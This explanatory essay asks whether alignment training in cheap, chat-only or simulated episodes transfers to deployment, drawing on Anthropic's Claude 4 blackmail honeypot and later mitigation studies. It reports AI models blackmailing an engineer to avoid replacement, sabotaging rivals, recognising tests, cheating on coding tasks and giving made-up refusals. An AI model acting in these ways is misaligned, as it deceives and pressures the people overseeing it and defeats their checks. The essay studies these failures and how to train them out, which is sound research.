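# Does alignment learned in cheap training episodes carry over to deployment?

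## What makes a training episode cheap, and what can go wrong

Alignment training is the part of a language model's development in which the developer tries to make the model behave as intended, for example to help users and refuse seriously harmful requests. The training consists of episodes. In each episode, the model attempts one bounded task, such as answering a question or repairing a program, and receives a score. Deployment is the model's use after training, with real users and real consequences.

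Copying deployment closely is expensive, so most training does not do it. A *cheap episode* is a training episode in which the developer shortens, simplifies or simulates some part of deployment to reduce the cost. *Full-fidelity deployment* means the real conditions of use, with their full length, tools, users and consequences. *Fidelity* is how closely an episode matches those conditions in what the model sees, what it can do, how the world responds and what earns reward. Good behaviour *transfers* if the model learns it in cheap episodes and also shows it in deployment.

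### How a language model becomes an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

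Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and developers also use it to try to instil values. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company post-trained its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to be an effective assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the model should act.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the assistant's side of example transcripts. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples. Imitating examples teaches the model what an answer looks like but gives no direct signal about which of two plausible answers is better. Reinforcement learning (RL) provides that signal. The model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

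The judge can be a person, another AI model or a program. For InstructGPT, people compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model was trained to predict their choices. The reward model then scored the main model's answers to 31,000 prompts. An AI judge can replace the human raters, sometimes guided by a written list of principles. A program can judge tasks with checkable results, for example by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes fine-tuning as teaching form, preference training as teaching taste and program-checked rewards as teaching judgement. Honesty and restraint are hard to check with a program, so alignment training depends heavily on human and AI judges. Lambert calls the reward from learned preferences a proxy at best.

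### Why developers make episodes cheaper

A chat answer is quick to produce and score, but an agent's work takes longer on both counts. An agent is a language model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Each episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of everything the agent observed and did. At each step, the model writes some text and then waits for another system to reply. *PEARL* (2026) reports a training run of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. Generating trajectories took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many processors as the stage that updated the model.

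An obvious way to reduce the compute an episode needs is to limit its length. *AgentMath* (2025), a method for training models to solve mathematics problems with tools, cuts long trajectories into segments and resumes unfinished ones in a later round, which makes training 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast. The method also caps the total length and the total number of tool calls. These caps shorten trajectories, whereas segmenting alone only spreads them over several rounds.

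*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists expense, safety risks and privacy among the reasons for using stand-ins for real systems, and adds that real environments are irreproducible, so failures in them are costly. The usual stand-in is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent's actions should have no outside effect. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a trip-planning benchmark partly because it runs in a local sandbox, free of charge and in many copies at once, whereas tasks on the open web incur large fees for outside services.

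Sandboxes take work to build, so some developers use a simulator, which is a program or language model that invents the environment's responses. *EnvSimBench* (2026) presents language-model simulation as an alternative to hand-built environments, which are expensive and cover a narrow range of situations, but warns that an agent in a hallucinated environment is optimising a corrupted reward.

Long episodes are also harder to judge. A rater can easily compare two short answers. To judge an agent that spent a day in a company's files, the rater must reconstruct what it did, and whether the work caused harm may depend on events that have not happened yet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, consider accurate judgement of complex behaviour one of the main obstacles to aligning agents directly, along with the extra labour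 and computing. They also observe that training with tools and many steps typically aims at capabilities, not alignment. Where that is so, models practise skills in more realistic settings than they practise restraint.

### Four parts of an episode, four ways to cheapen it

RL theory describes an episode as a Markov decision process (MDP). At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, the transition is the physics of warming and cooling, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Training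 searches for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward over $T$ steps:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Agents usually see only part of the state, through an observation such as a web page or an error message. A developer can therefore simplify the observations as well as the actions, transitions and rewards.

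Standard chat training is an extreme case, with $T = 1$. A prompt $x$ comes from a fixed dataset, the model's whole answer $y$ counts as one action, and the episode ends when the reward model $r_\theta$ scores it. The sum reduces to $\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x, y)]$. The transition drops out because the model never acts in a situation its answer has changed.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the four parts to classify the differences between a simulated process and the real one. The idea comes from robotics, where engineers have long trained controllers in simulation. The paper is about reliability, not alignment, but the classification works for alignment too. For example, a company might train an assistant to book its employees' travel.

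Training episodes can differ from deployment in *observation*, meaning what the assistant sees. In training, each request may be one tidy sentence, while in use it comes at the end of a forty-message thread in which the traveller has changed the date twice. A shorter context saves computing, but it removes the clutter the assistant will have to sort through to find what matters. Liu and colleagues add typing errors and other languages to this category, and cite a test of how often models' calls to software tools fail. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese values where the software expected English ones. This is evidence about the capability of 2025 models.

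*Action.* In training, the assistant can only search for flights, but in deployment it can also pay for them and cancel them. Without a payment tool in training, it can't practice leaving one alone. Liu and colleagues are more concerned with confusion between tools, for example when a real system offers several with overlapping functions or nearly identical names.

A language model can simulate the transition, which is how the environment responds to the assistant's actions. Simulated tools tend to return clean results, whereas real ones also return partial failures and incomplete data. For example, a simulated airline website might confirm every booking, while the real one might charge the card and then time out, so that the assistant has to work out whether it has bought a ticket.

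The reward can miss failures that happen after the episode is scored. For example, a rater scores an itinerary as soon as the assistant has written it, but the traveller misses the connection two weeks later. Liu and colleagues' own examples are rewards that count accuracy and ignore delay and expense. Scoring too early has the same defect, because the score omits something the developer cares about.

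The parts affect one another. Liu and colleagues note that a failed or late action also changes the outcome, and therefore the reward. Ending an episode early removes both transitions and reward, so an experiment that varies only the length of training episodes may not show whether the missing transitions or the missing reward caused the harm.

### Three failures

Liu and colleagues define the gap for a policy $\pi$ as $G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$, its score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality. The gap measures how much performance drops in deployment, but it is a poor guide to whether training went in the right direction. Suppose policy A scores 90 in simulation and 60 in deployment, and policy B scores 80 and 50. Both gaps are 30 points, but A is better in both settings, so the simulation ranks the policies correctly. If A instead scores 80 and 70 while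 B scores 78 and 75, the gaps are only 10 and 3 points, but the simulation ranks A higher even though B does better in deployment.

The second case is a *misleading reward*, which ranks a worse behaviour above one that full-fidelity results show to be better. The travel assistant's rater may prefer a short journey with a tight connection to a longer one that works. More training then produces more tight connections. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Lambert describes this penalty as a guard against over-optimisation. It limits how far a bad ranking can push the model but does not correct the ranking.

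Training can also fail when the reward is right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish *specification gaming*, where the designer's specification is flawed, from *goal misgeneralisation*, where the specification is correct but the system still competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The usual example, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is a video-game agent rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training the coin sits at the end of the level. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces such failures to training data that does not distinguish the intended goal from alternatives. The same problem can arise in cheap alignment episodes. Suppose a travel assistant always asks "Shall I book this?"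 in a chat where it has no means of booking. It may have learned to respect the traveller's money or to end its messages with a question, and only an episode with a payment tool can show which.

The remaining failure is that the model recognises the cheap setting and learns a habit tied to it. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test or simulation. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a task that measures whether models can tell training, evaluation and deployment apart, because a model that can do so could hide undesirable tendencies until deployment. This ability also matters during training, since if a model is rewarded only in episodes that look artificial, nothing in training discourages it from behaving differently elsewhere. The resulting habit could as easily be carelessness, learned in sandboxes where mistakes have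 no consequences, as deliberate deception.

The agent in the coin game followed one rule everywhere, and levels with the coin in varied places would probably have exposed it. But a model that recognises the training setting follows one rule there and another elsewhere, so varying the episodes does not help much if they all share the features the model recognises.

Some of those features may be impossible to remove. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between two sources of a model's awareness of being tested: the task and the environment. To separate them, the institute's researchers summarised tasks from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, and reran them inside test scaffolding. Because the task stays roughly the same, any change in awareness between the original and the rerun points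 to the environment. The study considers awareness from the task perhaps unavoidable, since many of the dangers worth testing arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. Because this cue comes from the task, a better simulator would not remove it.

The failures can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out for flawed rewards and misgeneralised goals. Bad behaviour in deployment is therefore only weak evidence of which failure caused it.

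### Generalising across scaffolds and across situations

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young divide the question of transfer differently, by what changes between training and use. They mainly criticise safety questionnaires, which describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, but they argue that alignment training relies on the same two assumptions as these questionnaires. The first, *training-scaffold-generalisation*, is that good behaviour from training persists when someone puts the model in a scaffold. The second, *training-situation-generalisation*, is that it persists across the real situations the model will meet.

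They focus on scaffolds, which they consider the neglected half. Standard preference training compares two short answers to one short prompt, and agents differ from that setup in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. In their example of different inputs, a model answering a questionnaire is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position would see a chat about lunch, a cheerful email about a software update, a fire safety policy and a list of files, and would have to notice for itself that anything was at stake. An agent's outputs also differ, because it builds long actions out of small steps, each of which may look harmless. It also adapts to feedback over time, so a problem may become visible only after the fact.

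These three differences correspond fairly well to observation, action and transition. Internal processing has no obvious place among the four parts of an MDP. A scaffold can prompt the model to plan, store its notes and return them later, but these functions belong to the agent, not its environment. A developer could in principle copy the deployment environment perfectly and still see different behaviour because a customer's scaffold organises the model's reasoning differently.

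The evidence that scaffolds matter is strongest for capabilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite one simple scaffold that raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to up to 74%. With another, the share of solutions by OpenAI's o1-preview that beat the median human in a set of machine-learning competitions rose from 13.6% to 59.1%. These are older models, and the results don't show whether a scaffold changes a model's restraint as well as its skill. They also cite more relevant studies, in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents.

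They concede that this evidence is preliminary. In particular, it is unclear how large the difference in alignment is for a given amount of training. Some of their material can also be read more hopefully. Models that learned to reason through written safety rules before answering became harder to manipulate and acted covertly less often, so the method of training may matter as much as the setting.

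Training inside a scaffold is the natural response, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young approve of it, but they doubt it is enough. Customers can connect a model to scaffolds its developer has never seen, so good behaviour must carry over from the training scaffolds to new ones.

Generalisation across situations is the older and broader worry. A few tests can show that a car is safe because it will behave much the same on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see no basis for assuming that agents will be this consistent across situations, and a few serious lapses are enough to make an agent unsafe. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) lends this some support. Across eleven models and three training environments, whether safety training increased or reduced harmful behaviour depended on how the environment was designed. The study compared only artificial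 environments, so it shows that situations matter but not what happens in deployment.

### What an ideal test would look like

A direct test would begin with one model and one behaviour, such as asking before spending a user's money. The experimenter would train several copies of the model on that behaviour, each at a different fidelity: one in single-turn chat, one with simulated tools, and one with real accounts and small sums. Another copy would get no training in the behaviour, as a baseline for judging whether the cheap training helped. The experimenter would then deploy all the copies and count how often each one asked before spending.

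Changing one of the four parts at a time would show which saving did the harm. Giving each copy the same number of episodes would isolate the effect of fidelity, whereas giving each the same budget would answer the developer's practical question, because the same money pays for more cheap episodes. The experimenter would also need to measure deployed behaviour at several points in training, because a cheap reward may help at first and hurt later. Below some *fidelity threshold*, more training on that reward makes full-fidelity behaviour worse.

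The principle is familiar in RL. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) defines a simulator's fidelity as the real-world success of the policies trained in it, rather than its accuracy in predicting a fixed set of data. Robotics comes closest to the full experiment. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, using simulators with low, medium and high visual realism, then tested them on physical robots. Greater visual realism consistently raised real-world success across five tasks. Realistic physics also helped, but by less, in a comparison with simulators whose gravity, friction and bounce were deliberately distorted. These results suggest which kind of fidelity to prioritize when training robots to handle objects, but they don't imply that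 visual realism, or any counterpart of it, matters most for honesty or restraint.

Few studies do the same for the alignment of language models. Li and colleagues describe the evaluation of environment fidelity as under-researched, and *EnvSimBench* found no earlier systematic account of how faithful language-model simulators are. The reasons are probably practical. The experiment needs a group of models trained under realistic conditions, and cheap episodes exist to avoid that expense. Serious misconduct is also rare, so measuring it requires extensive deployment, and a careful developer would least want to release the models most likely to misbehave. Most researchers therefore use a more realistic test instead of deployment, or study one finished model whose training they did not control.

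## Claude 4: safety training in chat, failure with tools

After Anthropic's Claude 4 models misbehaved in staged tests in 2025, the company changed the training and ran it again, which few outside researchers can do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, and the misbehaviour appeared when the models worked as agents. The researchers also used staged tests to judge their changes, so their results compare cheap training with a more realistic but still artificial setting and include no measurements from deployment.

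### The blackmail test

Researchers call this kind of failure *agentic misalignment*: an agent takes a harmful action because it would help the agent avoid replacement or protect its goal. Anthropic described the best-known case in the system card for Claude 4, the safety report it published with the models. In the test, Claude Opus 4, the more capable of the two models, acts as an assistant at a fictional company and can read its emails. The emails imply that a new AI system will soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the switch is having an affair. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions given before the conversation, tells the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as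 more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values.

This is an extreme honeypot evaluation, a staged test that offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Anthropic built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84% rate was measured when the model had only those two options, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the company has never seen Claude do anything comparably serious in the real world.

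Models from other developers, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also blackmailed surprisingly often. Anthropic later added two more tests, in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. The misalignment rates below are averages over all three tests, unless they refer to blackmail alone.

### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues began with three hypotheses about the cause. The first was that the alignment training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, a case of misleading reward. The second was that the behaviour had spread from other training, such as episodes meant to improve the model's capabilities. The third was that the alignment training had a gap, because chat episodes never taught the model what to do as an agent under threat. On this view, the model reverted to patterns from pretraining. It would have treated the emails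 as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might, which often means badly, since much science fiction depicts AIs that way.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. They write that chat-based training had been enough for models that people mostly used in chat. This judgement rests on experience rather than a controlled comparison of the same model in chat and in action. Other researchers have made such comparisons with other models. The experiments concern what happened outside chat.

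Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for a general audience, describes one experiment. The company ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, using mainly alignment data, on a Haiku-class model, which is smaller than Sonnet and Opus models. The misalignment rate fell slightly and levelled off early. If the alignment training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. The early plateau suggests that more of the same chat episodes would not have helped much.

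In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used a scenario about sabotaging cancer research and varied only the AI character's name, which was either Claude or another name chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under the other names, although its rate as Claude was still quite high. Safety training had apparently linked some of the good behaviour to a character called Claude.

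The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. They left the stories out for a comparison model. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the honeypot tests, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Because both models had the same fine-tuning, the difference must come from the expectations about AI that the model had learned before fine-tuning.

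This evidence counts more clearly against the idea that training accidentally rewarded misaligned behavior than against the idea that misalignment spread from capability training. Part of the case against both is that misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning, but that run used episodes aimed at harmlessness. A run with the coding and computer-use episodes from Claude 4's training would have been a more direct test. Reducing misalignment with stories about admirable AIs also does not prove what caused it, since the stories might counteract a bad habit whatever its origin.

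### Training on near-copies of the test

The obvious fix was to train on scenarios very similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They sampled responses and used a language model to discard any in which the assistant took the unethical option. They used the remaining transcripts, about 10,000 (30 million tokens), for supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4.

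The misalignment rate fell from 22% to 15%. This is a small gain, given that the model had trained on thousands of examples of resisting the same kind of temptation while reading the same kind of emails. Selecting the transcripts with the preference model, the reward model Anthropic used in its chat training, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe this model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such settings. If so, the gap in the chat data affected the preference model as well as the model it was judging, and reinforcement learning in realistic episodes with that preference model might have done little good.

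The next version of the training data kept the scenarios but improved the responses. The researchers added instructions to the system prompt when generating responses, then removed the instructions before training. In the most effective set, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within society's rules, object loudly to unjust ones and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these responses reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

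Two of the sample transcripts show the difference. In one, written without added instructions, staff emails suggest that an AI managing boat repairs should sabotage a rival system. The AI analyses the rival's safety record at length, then rules out sabotage in a sentence or two about integrity. In the other, written with the best instructions, an AI could falsify performance data to save its position. It explains why this would be wrong, agrees that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels. Both AIs refuse, so they demonstrate the same action. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the model's answer, because Claude's private thinking before answering was switched off.

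A difference in the number of examples does not seem to explain the improvement, since some of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. Expanding the better-reasoned set to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate further, to about 1%.

But training on near-copies of the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the held-out measures in Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which an AI auditor simulates many different situations and scores how the model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model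 that was not trained on them.

### Advice for someone else's dilemma

The most efficient fix was training on ordinary chat. In the dataset Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice," a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The user is the one facing the dilemma. The assistant has no tools and only gives careful advice in line with the constitution.

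In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of network capacity. Attacks now move faster than the staff can respond, so the architect asks whether to raise the limit for automated action to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to choose a number. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting software take easily reversible steps on its own while people approve the dangerous ones. It also points out that the approval process might be made faster. The conversation is about human control of automated systems, but nothing in it threatens the assistant or gives it a chance to deceive anyone.

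Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of the best near-copies. The researchers describe this as a 28-fold gain in efficiency, which fits a comparison with the 85-million-token set. Compared with the 30-million-token set, which reached about 3%, the advice used a tenth of the data. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment, ahead of both near-copy sets. So the advice, unlike the near-copies, improved behaviour in situations it was not designed to resemble.

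The dataset took little compute to run but some care to write. Claude drafted each user's question, revised it, answered it with the constitution's principles in its instructions, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant passage of the constitution in view. Skipping the question revision raised the misalignment rate to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the untreated model's 22%, so almost all of the benefit depended on that step.

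### Documents and stories about Claude's character

If the explanations were what helped, teaching the constitution itself might help more. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a base model continues its pretraining on texts another model wrote for the purpose. Some texts imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. Others were stories about an AI character's decisions and state of mind, including how it sets boundaries or handles self-criticism. After ordinary chat fine-tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents.

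The 65% is the blackmail rate of a lightly fine-tuned base model, whereas the earlier 22% is the average over three tests for the finished Claude Sonnet 4. The documents reduced the 65% to 19%. This is a large fall, and the higher final rate doesn't mean the documents did worse than the advice, because they were used on a much less restrained model. The document dataset was also much bigger. A related mixture of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added text.

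They also tested whether the gains would last through reinforcement learning, which comes later and could overwrite them. They took four versions of a Haiku-class model, three of them already trained on the constitution documents, and trained each further on harmlessness episodes. The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout. As in the search for the cause, harmlessness episodes are a mild test, and the result doesn't show what long training on mathematics and code would do.

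### Tools that the model never needed

Another experiment changed the chat episodes themselves. Most of Claude's harmlessness episodes consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues left the user's message unchanged but added definitions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might be acceptable. They then used reinforcement learning to train models derived from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4, on mixtures with and without the altered episodes.

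The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present, so the model did not practise working as an agent. Mixing in these episodes still made scores on the honeypot tests improve faster. The researchers write in the introduction to their post that the training "substantially reduced agentic misalignment", but in the results section they report a "small but significant" improvement in the rate at which the model got better. The second description is safer to rely on because it is closer to the data, which are curves of honeypot scores during training.

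Of the four parts of an episode, the change affected almost only the observation. The model nominally had new actions, but it had no reason to take them, and so no chance to learn how an environment would respond. One possible explanation for the improvement is that the model had been using the absence of tools as a cue. If tool definitions appear in coding episodes and almost never in safety episodes, a model can learn to associate caution with prompts that lack them. Adding a few unused definitions would be an easy way to weaken that association. This is a conjecture, and since the researchers describe the tools and the system prompts as a package, the prompts may have contributed as much to the improvement.

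### Why one kind of chat worked and another did not

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, plain refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, better-reasoned refusals | 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, better-reasoned refusals | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
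| Chat advice without the final rewrite | not reported | 19% |

These figures contradict the simple lesson that a developer has to train agents in agentic episodes. How closely the training visibly resembled the target setting was a poor predictor of whether it would transfer. Claude 4's original chat training did not carry over to work with tools, but a small amount of different chat training did. The model also learned little from episodes that closely matched the test when the answers were plain refusals.

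The original chat episodes and the advice data taught the model different decisions. In the original episodes, a user asked for something harmful and the model learned to refuse. In the blackmail scenario, nobody asks for blackmail and the temptation comes from the model's own goal, so a habit of refusing bad requests does not obviously apply. The advice data dealt with this kind of temptation directly, because each user had a legitimate aim and an illegitimate shortcut. The roles and tools differed from the test, but the model had to make much the same judgement.

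That was partly by design, because the researchers generated the advice scenarios by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking which of the constitution's principles were relevant. The dataset was therefore fairly close to the test in subject, though very different in form. A developer who had not yet discovered the blackmail problem would not have known to create this dataset. The better score on the broad assessment suggests that the benefit extended beyond that subject, but it is unclear how far.

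Kutasov and colleagues emphasise the quality of the reasoning. Their impression is that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. The near-copies support this most clearly, because the model refused in both versions and only the rest of the answer changed. The rewriting experiment is harder to interpret, because bringing an answer closer to the constitution may improve the advice as well as the reasons for it. The 19% could therefore reflect worse examples rather than missing explanations.

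### Do reasons transfer better than demonstrations?

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a text that sets out how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations.

The first experiment used two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, and two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One spec attributed them to a belief in affordability, and the other to a liking for American things. Each copy was midtrained on documents about one of the specs, and both then received identical fine-tuning on statements such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The copy given the affordability spec then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while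 the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The midtraining documents determined which value each copy generalised. The cheese conversations could not have done this alone because they fit both values, just as levels with the coin always at the end could not teach an agent to want the coin.

The same method reduced agentic misalignment. Li and colleagues combined midtraining with single-turn chat training and tested the models as email agents that learn they may soon be replaced. Misalignment fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, and neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning on chat answers with written-out reasoning, without midtraining, reduced it to 48% and 14%, so training on explanations was enough to achieve much of the improvement in the newer model. With up to 80,000 examples, this second method matched the combined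 method on Qwen3-32B, and both approached zero. Midtraining therefore greatly reduced the data needed, but Qwen3-32B could reach similar results without it.

This experiment is less general than it looks for two reasons. The spec dealt specifically with self-preservation and protecting one's goals, which is what the test measures, and it drew on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The order of training was also unusual. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors explained that the models in the agentic tests had already learned to be assistants before midtraining, which normally comes first. The cheese experiment followed the normal order.

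Li and colleagues also compared three specs built around the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained the values behind them, and a third expanded them into many subrules, at the same length as the explanations. Explanations and subrules both improved on the bare rules, so more detailed instructions are a real alternative to giving reasons. But explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

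OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and midtrained it on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action. They midtrained another copy on documents in which the AIs choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, leaving out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

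On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored worst, as expected. In open-ended chat, the difference between those two mostly disappeared, and on one chat test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the other. On agentic tests, which covered covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of all three models were statistically indistinguishable.

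The documents in this study did give each AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative, but no later training had the model practise the behaviour as an assistant. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that documents have much less effect without demonstrations. It fits less well with the fall from 65% to 19% in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, where only generic chat followed the documents. OpenAI's stories also described AIs in general, not the character the model was meant to adopt, and the training in mathematics and code may have erased their effect. No single experiment separates these possibilities.

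Blackmail was an exception in OpenAI's results. On that test, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs, and both behaved better than the model trained on neither. Stories may have an unusually strong influence on behavior in the blackmail scenario, perhaps because it closely resembles a story. If so, a large improvement on that test would overstate how much such documents improve an agent's behavior in general.

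Chat data worked better in a replication by a different developer. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn conversations modelled on the difficult-advice data. Behaviour improved mildly or significantly on all four alignment tests, two of which required tools. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, but the team spent many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's capabilities. Their early models could also recall the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

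The DeepMind team found two problems with training on chat data. To teach the model when to act on its own initiative, they wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Training also sometimes made the model worse at using tools, because the new conversations contained no tool calls. A model that can't operate the email system won't send a blackmail threat, and it may give a made-up excuse that reads like a principled refusal. Researchers who train in chat and test with tools need to check whether the model can still use the tools before they count a lower rate of misconduct as better alignment. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped limit the damage.

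Together, these studies suggest that demonstrations carry over better when the model also learns why the behaviour is right, and that easily produced text can supply this explanation. They don't support the broader claim that reasons transfer and demonstrations do not. Training only on text about good conduct, without practice, has worked much less well.

### Models that recognise the test

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on small or mid-sized models, mainly from the Haiku and Sonnet classes. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model released since Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers have no systematic evidence on how the effects change with scale. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. The methods fill a gap in what the training covers, but a misleading reward elsewhere in training could still do harm.

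A more awkward limitation is that the models increasingly recognise the honeypots. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 52,000 prompts from the agentic misalignment suite, and it took a deceptive action only twice, but it was also significantly more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity early and late in post-training. On scenarios very similar to those it had trained on, the feature that had grown most was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". Training on near-copies of the test scenarios may therefore have partly taught the model to spot honeypots, though comparing two stages cannot show which episodes were responsible.

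To find out how much recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to fiction and testing, which pushed the model towards treating its situation as real. Misaligned behaviour increased in some scenarios, mostly because the model became more willing to follow harmful instructions and seldom because it pursued its own goals. Even in the worst case, it behaved no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Recognising the test therefore explains some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

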